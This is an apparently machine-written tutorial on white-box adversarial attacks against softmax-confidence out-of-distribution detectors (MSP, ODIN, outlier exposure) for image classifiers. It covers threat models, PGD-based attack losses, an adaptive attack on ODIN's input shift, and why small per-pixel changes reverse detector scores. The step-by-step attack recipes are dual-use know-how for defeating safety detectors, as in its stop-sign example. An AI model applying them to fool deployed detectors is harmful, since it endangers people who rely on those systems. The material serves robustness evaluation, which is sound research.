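# White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Softmax-Confidence Out-of-Distribution Detectors

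## What does a softmax-confidence detector compute, and what may the attacker change?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting images that belong to none of those classes, so that the system can reject them instead of labelling them. The simplest OOD detectors use only the classifier's confidence. They work fairly well on ordinary images but very badly on images that an attacker has altered, even when the change is too small to notice. These altered images are a kind of adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make a model err.

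A classifier needs a detector because it can only choose from a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) point out in *Better the Devil you Know* that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 will put a handwritten 3 or a mushroom into one of these ten classes, though neither belongs in any of them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) say in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, that an ideal system should tell whether an image's true class is on the list and, if so, pick the right class. Images whose true class is on the list are in-distribution (ID).

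### From logits to a verdict

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the k logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose a toy classifier has three classes: dog, cat and truck. Given a clear photograph of a dog, it produces the logits 7, 3 and −2, and softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.98. Given a photograph of a mailbox, which belongs to none of the classes, it produces 4, 2 and 2, and "dog" gets 0.79. A detector that accepts an image only when the largest probability exceeds a threshold of 0.9 would accept the dog and reject the mailbox.

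The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the mailbox gets a high confidence of 0.79 even though it belongs to none of the classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −50, −52 and −52 would also give 0.79, however poorly the image matched every class. Second, the exponential function makes the confidence sensitive to changes in the logits. If the mailbox's "dog" logit rises from 4 to 6, its probability rises from 0.79 to 0.96 and the detector accepts the image.

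Two measures of detector quality are very common. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. It doesn't depend on a threshold. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, which is a fairly demanding setting. A lower FPR95 is better.

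### Three detectors

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** The toy detector above is already the real one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest class probability as the confidence score:

S(x) = max(p₁, …, pₖ)

They did not think softmax confidence could be read directly as the probability that a prediction is correct. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They argued only that OOD images tend to score lower than ID images, which is enough for a detector. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on scene photographs from the SUN dataset, yet MSP separated them from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95%. MSP separated typeface letters from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 85%. They did not compare MSP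 with any earlier detector, so the relevant baseline is the 50% AUROC of random guessing. A decade later, *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing among OOD detectors, still describes MSP as the most cited detector that can be added to an already trained model.

**ODIN.** Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the trained network as it was and changed the score in two ways. The first change divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

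S(x; T) = max over i of exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

At T = 1 this is MSP. Liang and colleagues often used T = 1000, which flattens all the probabilities almost to 1/k. That sounds self-defeating, but it changes the order of the images, as a third picture shows, a dog that looks rather like a cat:

| Image | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
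| Clear dog | 7, 3, −2 | 0.98 | 0.33478 |
| Cat-like dog | 6, 5, −4 | 0.73 | 0.33455 |
| Mailbox | 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.33378 |

At T = 1 the cat-like dog scores below the mailbox because "cat" is a close runner-up, but at T = 1000 it scores above the mailbox. The scores then differ only slightly, but a threshold of 0.334 separates the dogs from the mailbox. Liang and colleagues explain the effect with a Taylor expansion. For large T the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which tends to be wider for ID images. At lower temperatures a second term, the average squared gap, reduces the score. That term also tends to be larger for ID images, since a dog resembles a cat but not a truck, so it lowers their scores more and makes them harder to distinguish from OOD images.

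ODIN's second change shifts the image itself before scoring it. The detector computes the gradient of the log score with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each pixel value would have to move to raise confidence, and moves every value by a small amount η in that direction:

x′ = x + η · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The final score is S(x′; T). The original paper writes ε for the size of this shift, but here η is the shift size and ε is the attacker's budget. To first order, the shift raises the log score by η times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same starting score, so the shift tends to raise ID scores more and separate the two groups. The shift is one step of the kind an attacker repeats to get an OOD image accepted.

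On unattacked images, ODIN can greatly reduce FPR95 compared with MSP. With a DenseNet (a common network design) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 34.7% for MSP to 4.3% for ODIN. With a Wide ResNet, it fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. Outliers that closely resemble the training data remained hard to detect. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as outliers, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

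To get these results, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and chose the T and η that minimised FPR95 on them. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), a later revision of the method, notes that this meant searching over 21 values of η for each dataset. A deployed detector would not have samples of the outliers it will encounter. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter, but Zhang and colleagues say that tuning on test data can make results over-optimistic, and they require separate validation images.

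**Outlier exposure (OE).** Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, left the score alone and changed the training. Besides the labelled ID images, the classifier sees a large set of auxiliary outliers and learns to be unsure about them. The quantity that training minimises is

average over ID images of −log p(correct class) + λ · average over outliers of H(U; p)

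where H(U; p) = −(1/k)(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) is the cross-entropy from the network's output to the uniform distribution U. It is smallest, at log k, when all classes get equal probability. In the toy example the mailbox contributes 1.57 against a minimum of 1.10, so training would push its three logits closer together. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and took their outliers for CIFAR from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection scraped from the web, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR.

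Training a classifier to be unsure about one varied set of outliers was meant to make it unsure about others too, and on unattacked data it largely did. Averaged over several unseen outlier datasets, MSP's AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Real, varied images seem to be necessary. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

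Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, the opposite of ODIN's convention, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 is not, so the 9.5% cannot be compared directly with ODIN's 4.3%.

A fairer comparison comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, who tested all three detectors with the same DenseNet design, averaged over six OOD datasets. They tuned ODIN on random noise, without looking at the test outliers. These are their results on unattacked images, in per cent, with FPR95 in the sense defined above:

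| Detector | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.7 | 91.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| ODIN | 25.8 | 93.9 | 58.8 | 83.6 |
| OE | 4.5 | 98.5 | 56.5 | 87.7 |

So ODIN still has an advantage when tuned fairly, though it is smaller than the headline figure suggests. OE is far ahead on CIFAR-10, but it requires extra training and a suitable set of outliers. On CIFAR-100, even OE accepts more than half of the OOD images at this threshold without any attack.

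### What the attacker knows and may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely. Sehwag and colleagues assume the attacker also knows any defences and the training and test data, on the principle that a system's security should not depend on secrecy. Chen and colleagues' attacks rely essentially on access to the network's weights, which let the attacker compute how the score responds to each pixel value. A real attacker may know less, so white-box results are close to the worst case.

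The attacker may not change the image freely. Chen and colleagues define the permitted perturbations δ of an image x as

B(x, ε) = all δ such that no entry of δ exceeds ε in size and x + δ is a valid image

The first condition limits the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. It does not limit how many values change, so the attacker may alter all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), raising some and lowering others. The second condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, the valid range for an image.

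An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number, or grey level, from 0 to 255. A budget of ε = 1/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to one grey level, and 8/255 allows up to eight, about 3% of the full range. With the larger budget, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below 0. For comparison, the shift η that Chen and colleagues used for ODIN on CIFAR-10 was 0.0014, roughly a third of one grey level.

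Budgets vary between studies, so their results may not be directly comparable. Chen and colleagues mostly used 1/255. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) used 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger images.

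All of this assumes that a small enough change alters neither what an image shows nor whether it is ID or OOD. Chen and colleagues write Ω(x) for the set of perturbations that preserve an image's meaning, and the small ball B(x, ε) stands in for it in practice. If the assumption holds, x and x + δ have the same correct verdict, so a detector that changes its verdict has made an error. The premise is assumed rather than measured, but it's hard to dispute when colours move by only one grey level, or 1/255.

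The premise is weaker when the OOD input is random noise, which has no meaning to preserve. Sehwag and colleagues still limit the distance in that case to show how close a successful attack lies to an arbitrary starting point. They grant that an attacker who starts from noise could reasonably ignore the limit.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that recognises traffic signs. In an outlier attack, an attacker perturbs an image of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In an inlier attack, an attacker perturbs an image of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the system fails to act on it.

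Both differ from the more familiar attack on the classifier, which ignores the detector and tries to get a dog labelled as a cat. Lorenz and colleagues complain that the literature has often failed to separate attacks on the detector from attacks on the classifier. Under the premise above, an attacked photograph of a dog is still ID because it still shows a dog, so a detector that accepts it has made no mistake, even though the classifier has. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for this reading. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 1/255, and MSP, with its threshold set to reject 5% of clean ID images, rejected only 10.75% of the attacked ones. This evidence is limited, because such attacks often make the classifier very confident in the wrong class, and MSP accepts any image with high confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*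 (2026) documents this effect. MSP's AUROC for separating clean images from images with an attack on the classifier was 37% at 2/255 and only 2.3% at 8/255.

### Counting errors under attack

Let G(x) = 1 mean that the detector accepts x, and G(x) = 0 that it rejects x. The ordinary detection error is the average of two shares: the ID images that the detector rejects and the OOD images that it accepts. Chen and colleagues define robust OOD detection by putting the attacker into both halves:

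error = ½ · (share of ID images x for which some δ in Ω(x) gives G(x + δ) = 0) + ½ · (share of OOD images x for which some δ in Ω(x) gives G(x + δ) = 1)

An attack succeeds if any permitted perturbation puts an image's score on the wrong side of the detector's threshold. An ID image is therefore safe only if its lowest score over all permitted perturbations stays above the threshold, and an OOD image only if its highest score stays at or below it. Stoica and colleagues likewise describe the threat as minimising the score of ID images and maximising that of OOD images.

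Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they search for one that fools the detector, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and projects the result back into the permitted range after each one. The search yields a lower bound on the true error. Finding a perturbation that fools the detector proves a failure, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

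The same measures as before apply to attacked images, but AUROC can fall well below 50% because it measures how often an ID image scores higher than an OOD image. Suppose two attacked ID images score 0.3 and 0.4, and two attacked OOD images score 0.8 and 0.9. The ID image scores lower in all four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0%. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 50%, so a value near 0% means the detector ranks almost every pair backwards.

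Chen and colleagues report the minimum detection error over all thresholds, which cannot exceed 50% however badly the scores are scrambled. With a threshold below every score, the detector accepts every image, so it makes no errors on ID images and errs on every OOD image, for an average error of 50%. A threshold above every score makes it reject every image, which also gives 50%. In their test of MSP on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the AUROC is 10.34% and the detection error is 50.00%, so the reversal is visible only in the AUROC. Liang and colleagues use "detection error" for the error at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. This error can exceed 50%, and one of their results for MSP on clean data is 52.1%.

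FPR95 also needs careful interpretation when the attacker perturbs both ID and OOD images, because the threshold is then set to accept 95% of the attacked ID images. The attack lowers those images' scores, so the threshold drops too, and the detector accepts almost every OOD image. A deployed detector would more likely keep a threshold chosen on clean images. The same attack would then cause both false rejections and false acceptances, but FPR95 counts the whole effect as false acceptances.

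Accepting low scores and rejecting high ones would repair a reversed detector only if every input were attacked. On clean images the original order still holds, and the detector cannot distinguish clean images from attacked ones by the score alone.

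## How does the attack push confidence in the wrong direction?

To fool a detector that uses softmax confidence, an attacker has to make the classifier's output flatter for an ID image and more peaked for an OOD image. Chen and colleagues do both with a short procedure (Algorithm 1), which they use against MSP, ODIN and OE. It suits MSP well, with or without OE training, but suits ODIN less well because it omits ODIN's temperature and input shift.

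### Algorithm 1 line by line

The procedure takes an image x, the network, the budget ε, a number of steps m and a step size ξ, and it returns a perturbation δ. With k classes and probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, it runs like this:

```
choose δ at random from B(x, ε)
repeat m times:
    x′ = x + δ
    if x is ID:    ℓ = −(1/k)(log p₁ + … + log pₖ)
    if x is OOD:   ℓ = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ)
    δ′ = δ − ξ · sign(∇ℓ(x′))
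    δ  = the member of B(x, ε) closest to δ′
return δ
```

The first line adds a random offset between −ε and ε to every colour value. Without this offset, the attack would start at the original image, which might lie on a flat part of the loss where the gradient gives no direction. The offset will often move the starting point off the flat part.

The next lines run the network on the perturbed image and compute the loss ℓ, which the attacker tries to reduce. For an ID image, the loss is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. OE training minimises the same quantity on its outliers, but it adjusts the network's weights, whereas the attacker adjusts the pixels. For an OOD image, the loss is the entropy of the output, which falls to zero when any one class has all the probability.

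Backpropagation then gives the derivative of ℓ with respect to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. The attack uses only the signs of these derivatives, lowering a value by ξ if its derivative is positive and raising it by ξ if its derivative is negative. Because the budget limits each value separately, this step reduces ℓ, to first order, as much as any step of that size can.

The last line of the loop is the projection. It finds the closest member of B(x, ε), which here only requires clipping. An offset above ε becomes ε, an offset below −ε becomes −ε, and a colour value outside the valid range becomes the nearest valid value.

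Chen and colleagues set ε = 1/255, ξ = 1/255 and m = 10. Take one colour value in the mailbox picture, stored as grey level 120, and suppose that brightening it reduces the loss:

| Moment | Offset before clipping | Offset after clipping | Grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | −0.4/255 | −0.4/255 | 119.6 |
| Step 1 | 0.6/255 | 0.6/255 | 120.6 |
| Step 2 | 1.6/255 | 1/255 | 121 |
| Step 3 | 2/255 | 1/255 | 121 |

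The value stays at 121 while its derivative keeps the same sign. If the sign changes, the next step takes it back to 120, and another takes it to 119. After its first clipping, a value is therefore always a whole grey level, so most of the attacked picture can be saved in an ordinary image file without rounding. The exceptions are values whose derivative changes sign at every step, because they never reach the limit and so keep their fractional part.

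Ten steps are enough to cross the whole permitted range, which takes only two when the step size equals the budget. With the same step size and a budget of 8/255, crossing would take sixteen. The number of steps can determine whether a defence looks good. Sehwag and colleagues cite adversarial logit pairing, a training method meant to protect ImageNet classifiers, whose extra robustness nearly disappeared when evaluators ran PGD for longer. Algorithm 1 also returns its last perturbation, even if an earlier one did more damage. Both points matter when a detector seems to withstand the attack, but not much when it has already collapsed after ten steps.

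### What the two losses do to the logits

By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel value is a sum over the classes:

∂ℓ/∂(pixel) = sum over j of (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂(pixel))

The second factor depends on the network, but the first depends only on the loss and the current output. We can therefore work out the first by hand and see which logits the attack pushes up and which it pushes down.

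For the ID loss, start from log pⱼ = zⱼ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)). Averaging over the classes and changing the sign gives

ℓ = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)) − (z₁ + … + zₖ)/k

The derivative of the first term with respect to zⱼ is exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is pⱼ. The derivative of the second is 1/k. Hence

∂ℓ/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − 1/k

For the clear dog in the toy classifier, with logits 7, 3 and −2, the gradient is 0.65 for "dog", −0.32 for "cat" and −0.33 for "truck". The attack moves against the gradient, so it pushes toward a lower "dog" logit and higher "cat" and "truck" logits.

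Lowering MSP directly would give the attacker very small gradients when the model is confident. If class 1 has the highest probability, MSP is p₁, and its derivative is p₁(1 − p₁) with respect to z₁ and −p₁pⱼ with respect to any other logit zⱼ. All of these derivatives approach zero as p₁ approaches 1. In the dog example, the derivative with respect to the "dog" logit is only 0.018. With ten classes and a leading probability of 0.9999, the derivative with respect to the leading logit is 0.0001, compared with 0.90 for the cross-entropy loss. ID images often start with p₁ close to 1, so the attacker would often have almost no gradient to follow at the start.

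A small gradient doesn't shrink the attack's step, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. However, in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit is about 17 above the rest. The term p₁(1 − p₁) then becomes exactly 0, and the attack loses the part of its direction that would have lowered the leading logit. The cross-entropy loss avoids this if the program computes log-probabilities directly from the logits.

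However, the cross-entropy loss pushes towards a uniform output, which is more than a low MSP requires. A tie between "dog" and "cat" would be enough to bring the MSP down to about 0.5, and the gradient of MSP is concentrated almost entirely on those two classes. The cross-entropy loss puts as much weight on raising "truck" as on raising "cat", though the "truck" logit is nine units behind. This may waste some of a tight perturbation budget.

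For OOD images the loss is the entropy, H. When one logit zⱼ rises, pⱼ rises at the rate pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and every other pᵢ falls at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Entropy changes with each pᵢ at the rate −(log pᵢ + 1). Multiplying these rates and adding them up gives

∂H/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1) + pⱼ · (sum over i of pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1))

The sum in the last bracket equals 1 − H, so most of the terms cancel:

∂H/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H)

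The derivative of the entropy H with respect to a class's logit is negative if the class's probability is above exp(−H) and positive if it is below. To reduce entropy, the attack therefore raises the logits of classes that are already likely and lowers the others. For the mailbox, the logits are 4 for "dog" and 2 for each of the other two classes, so H is 0.67 and exp(−H) is 0.51. The derivatives are −0.34 for "dog" and 0.17 for each of the others, so the attack raises the logit for "dog", which was already the most likely class.

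At a uniform output, every log pⱼ equals −log k and H equals log k, so the derivatives of H with respect to the logits are all zero. OE trains the network to produce this output for outliers, so a perfectly trained OE classifier would give the entropy attack no gradient to follow. Maximising the cross-entropy to uniform instead would not help, because its derivatives, pⱼ − 1/k, are also zero there. The entropy gradient is also zero when several classes tie exactly and the rest have zero probability, as in a fifty-fifty split between two classes.

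Taking the sign of the gradient partly solves this. If the output is 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the derivatives are only −0.0067, 0.0033 and 0.0033, but the attack still takes full steps. If the output is exactly uniform, the gradient and its sign are zero, so the image doesn't change. When the probabilities agree to about seven digits, rounding errors determine the direction. Even a correct sign favours the class that is slightly ahead, which may not be the one the attacker could raise most easily. The random start helps only if the output varies somewhere within the permitted range.

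Real OE classifiers don't seem to be flat enough to stop the attack. Chen and colleagues plotted the scores of an OE classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as outliers, and the attacked outliers moved towards a confidence of 1. The search could still have got stuck on some images without this being visible in the average. On those images, the detector would look more robust than it is.

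### Other objectives

Sehwag and colleagues avoid the flat spot by choosing a target class t in advance and pushing the OOD image towards it. They use two losses. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log pₜ, whose derivative is pₜ − 1 for the target's logit and pⱼ for each of the others. The second works on the logits directly:

ℓ = max(largest other logit − zₜ, −κ)

The loss has a derivative of −1 for the target and 1 for the strongest rival until the target leads by κ, a margin the attacker chooses. After that, the loss is constant.

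The direct route is to drop the substitute loss altogether and move the image up or down the detector's own score. Several recent papers do this. *RODEO* (2025), on training outlier detectors to withstand attack, writes the step as

x ← x + α · sign(∇(y · O(x)))

where α is the step size, O is a score that is high for outliers, and y is 1 for ID images and −1 for outliers. Stoica and colleagues do the same, under the names PGD-min for ID images and PGD-max for OOD images.

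The table compares the size of each objective's derivative with respect to the leading logit, for ten classes. The other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, and any target is the leading class. At uniform output all classes tie, so the MSP value there is for a program that picks one of them as the maximum.

| Objective | Uniform output | Leading class at 0.5 | Leading class at 0.9999 |
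|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to uniform | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.55 | 0.0011 |
| MSP itself | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Cross-entropy to a target | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| Logit loss, before the margin κ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An inlier attack usually starts on the right of this table, and an outlier attack on an OE classifier starts on the left. Algorithm 1 is therefore well suited to inlier attacks and poorly suited to outlier attacks on OE classifiers, while the reverse is true of climbing or descending MSP. An attacker can combine methods, using cross-entropy to uniform for ID images and a targeted loss for OOD images.

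A target has another use. Entropy gets the mailbox accepted under some label or other, but an attacker who wants a car to stop needs the label "stop sign". The price is that some targets are much harder to reach. Sehwag and colleagues tried both losses, with a budget of 8/255, on a CIFAR-10 classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Starting from ImageNet pictures, they got these success rates, in per cent:

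| Loss | Random target | Least likely class as target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| Logit loss | 39.5 | 4.6 |

The choice of target mattered far more than the choice of loss. These figures count how often the model assigned the image to the target class, not how often the image got past a detector. An attacker who only wants the image accepted can try every class and keep whichever works best, so a test with one random target probably understates the danger.

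Some evidence suggests that descending MSP is a weak inlier attack, but it is mixed. Stoica and colleagues attacked ID images from CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. Under attack, AUROC was 18.5% for MSP and 3.7% for GEN, a generalised entropy score computed from the same softmax output. This gap is consistent with MSP's gradient fading near certainty. On CIFAR-10, however, the two AUROCs were close, at 27.9% and 26.0%. Running Algorithm 1's cross-entropy loss on the same networks would show how much of MSP's apparent resistance comes from the attack, but they report no such test.

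The number of steps, like the objective, varies between papers. Stoica and colleagues use 40. Sehwag and colleagues use 100 to 1,000 and report that their attacks usually converge within 100. When one doesn't, they continue until the loss levels off. *RODEO* uses up to 1,000 steps with ten random restarts, which reduces the risk that one unlucky starting point makes a detector look safe.

No choice of objective can help if the logits barely respond to the pixels, because the second factor in the chain rule is then close to zero. Sehwag and colleagues may have met this problem with a classifier trained, in a similar way to OE, to give uniform probabilities on synthetic outliers. Within a budget of 16/255, at most 47.5% of their attacked outliers got past it, and the rate stayed well below 100% even with no limit on the perturbation. They suspect uninformative gradients, which must be at least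 part of the explanation. Without a limit, an attacker can turn any outlier into an ID image, and this detector accepts 95% of those, so PGD failed to find perturbations that existed.

### Attacking the whole of ODIN

Algorithm 1 as printed differentiates the plain softmax output, at T = 1 and without ODIN's shift. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it a white-box attack on MSP and OE, but an "indirect, gray-box attack" on ODIN and on OE combined with ODIN. The instructions for their released code, reproduced in the OECD's catalogue entry *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, are consistent with that description. A single command evaluates both MSP and ODIN under attack, with no separate setting for attacking ODIN. The command alone doesn't prove that both detectors receive the same attacked images, but the paper's wording makes this very likely.

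The derivative of ODIN's log score with respect to the logit zⱼ is (1 − pⱼ)/T for the leading class and −pⱼ/T for the others, with the probabilities computed at temperature T. At T = 1000, each of the k classes has a probability close to 1/k however certain the classifier is, so the derivatives are about (1 − 1/k)/T and −1/(kT). Dividing by T makes them small, but they don't fade near certainty or at uniform output, and taking the sign of the gradient removes the factor 1/T.

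For a confident ID image, this is nearly the direction that Algorithm 1 already takes. Multiplied by T, the derivatives of ODIN's log score for the clear dog are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, while the cross-entropy loss gives 0.65, −0.32 and −0.33. The two directions differ noticeably only as the attack succeeds and the output flattens. This supports the view in *HALO* (2025), another paper on robust training, that moving the softmax output towards or away from uniform works against MSP, GEN and ODIN. *HALO* adds that other kinds of score, such as those based on Mahalanobis distance, need their own attack.

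With OOD images the mismatch can be larger. Suppose an attack could bring the mailbox to either of two sets of logits:

| Logits (dog, cat, truck) | MSP | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 0 | 0.99975 | 0.33534 |
| 9, 1, −10 | 0.99966 | 0.33634 |

The first set has the lower entropy, so Algorithm 1 would select it. The second has the higher ODIN score at T = 1000, and the difference of 0.001 is as large as the original difference between the clear dog and the mailbox. Once one class has nearly all the probability, entropy hardly depends on how far the other classes' logits are below the largest one, but ODIN's score still does.

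ODIN may therefore look robust because an attack was badly aimed. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test at 1/255, ODIN's AUROC under attack was 28.45%, compared with 10.34% for MSP on the same kind of network. Part of that difference may come from ODIN and part from the attack, but they didn't attack the full ODIN score, which could have separated the two effects. Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN with 100 steps of targeted cross-entropy, which raises the probability of a class but doesn't directly target the ODIN score. At 8/255, none of the outliers that started as random noise got past ODIN with a DenseNet, while nearly all did with a Wide ResNet. The DenseNet may be harder to attack from noise, or the attack may have needed a better objective.

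An adaptive attack on ODIN has to differentiate the score the detector uses, S(x′ + s; T), where s is the detector's shift. Liang and colleagues compute the shift from the sign of a gradient, which takes one round of backpropagation through the network. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so a small change in the image normally leaves the shift unchanged. Treating the shift as a constant in the backward pass therefore gives the exact gradient of the full score, except at the points where some entry of the sign flips.

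One step of the attack then looks like this:

1. At the current image x′ = x + δ, compute the shift as ODIN does: s = η · sign(∇ log S(x′; T)).
2. Hold s constant and compute h = ∇ log S(x′ + s; T).
3. Subtract ξ · sign(h) from δ for an ID image, or add it for an OOD image.
4. Clip as in Algorithm 1, and return to the first line with a newly computed shift.

This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one. It follows backward pass differentiable approximation, a general method that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes for defences that preprocess the image. The attacker runs the real preprocessing in the forward pass and replaces it in the backward pass with something simple, often the identity function. According to the review, an attack can become much weaker if it skips the real preprocessing in the forward pass too. Sehwag and colleagues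 use this approach against feature squeezing, a defence that simplifies the image before classifying it.

With ODIN, the attacker needs to recompute the shift as the image changes, because a shift saved from the original image would soon be out of date. When an entry of the gradient changes sign, the corresponding entry of the shift changes by 2η. With the η that Chen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, that is about 0.7 of a grey level, not much less than the attacker's own step. These jumps can also make the score worsen from one step to the next, so it's sensible to keep the best perturbation found and not just the last one.

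*An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) also accounts for the shift. Its attack starts from an image of random noise and works on the ten logits that a CIFAR-10 network produces for the already shifted image. Any change in those logits therefore includes the effect of the shift, and an attacker who knows T can compute ODIN's score directly from them.

An attack on the full detector can be weaker than an attack on the underlying score alone. Stoica and colleagues found that an adaptive attack on their own randomised detector did less damage than plain PGD on the underlying score. For ODIN, an evaluator can run both Algorithm 1 and the attack on the full score, check every result with the real detector, and count an image as a detector failure if either attack succeeds.

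## Why is a change of one grey level per pixel enough?

Changing a single colour value by one grey level has almost no effect on a classifier's output. But the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image at once, raising or lowering each one so that every change pushes the output the same way. Together these small effects can shift the logits far enough for the detector to label an in-distribution image as out-of-distribution, or the reverse.

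### Adding up 3,072 small effects

Let g be the gap between the leading logit and the average of the others. For a small perturbation δ, the network is roughly linear:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + sum over i of δᵢ · (∂g/∂xᵢ)

No δᵢ may exceed ε in size, so the attacker's best choice is to set each one to ε or −ε, depending on the sign of its derivative. All the terms then have the same sign, and the gap moves by

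ε · (sum over i of |∂g/∂xᵢ|)

Suppose, for illustration, that the derivatives average 0.5 in absolute value. Changing one colour value by one grey level then moves the gap by 0.5/255, or about 0.002, and 3,072 such changes move it by about 6.

Random noise of the same size would change the gap far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every derivative were 0.5 in size and the signs of the changes were random, the gap would typically move by only 0.11. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues regard this difference as the hallmark of adversarial noise in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). A classifier can therefore be steady under ordinary camera noise and still fail under attack.

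Now take a classifier with ten classes in which one logit leads nine equal ones. An ID image has a lead of 8, which gives an MSP of 0.997, and an OOD image has a lead of 2, which gives 0.451. The attacker moves each lead by 6 in the harmful direction:

| Image | Lead | MSP | Score at T = 1000 | Same, after ODIN's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, clean | 8 | 0.997 | 0.10072 | 0.10092 |
| OOD, clean | 2 | 0.451 | 0.10018 | 0.10037 |
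| ID, attacked | 2 | 0.451 | 0.10018 | 0.10037 |
| OOD, attacked | 8 | 0.997 | 0.10072 | 0.10092 |

The two images have swapped scores. Even a shift of slightly more than 3 for each image would have reversed their order, so an average derivative of 0.25 would have been just enough.

The attacked ID image still gets its correct label because its leading logit is still ahead by 2. The attacker would have to close the whole gap of 8 to fool the classifier, but only has to bring the lead below 4.4 to fool a detector with a threshold of 0.9.

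### Why ODIN does not escape

In this example, no temperature can restore the original order, because the score at temperature T, 1/(1 + 9 · exp(−g/T)), increases with g at every T. When the other logits are unequal, temperature can change the order, as it did for the cat-like dog. But at T = 1000 the score ranks images almost exactly by g, which the attack has changed. Raising the temperature further would not help. Liang and colleagues found that detection barely changed above T = 100, and proved that without the input shift the detection error approaches a constant as T grows.

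ODIN's input shift does not help, because it is itself one small step of the outlier attack. In the linear model, a shift of η = 0.0014 adds 0.0014 × 3,072 × 0.5, or about 2.15, to the lead of every image, ID or OOD. All four scores rise, but their order stays reversed, as the last column of the table shows.

ODIN's shift helps on clean images because ID images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images, but under attack those larger gradients hurt detection. If an ID image's absolute derivatives add up to G, the attack lowers its gap by εG and ODIN's shift restores only ηG. With ε = 1/255, or 0.0039, the net loss is about 0.0025 · G, so the gap falls further for ID images with larger gradients.

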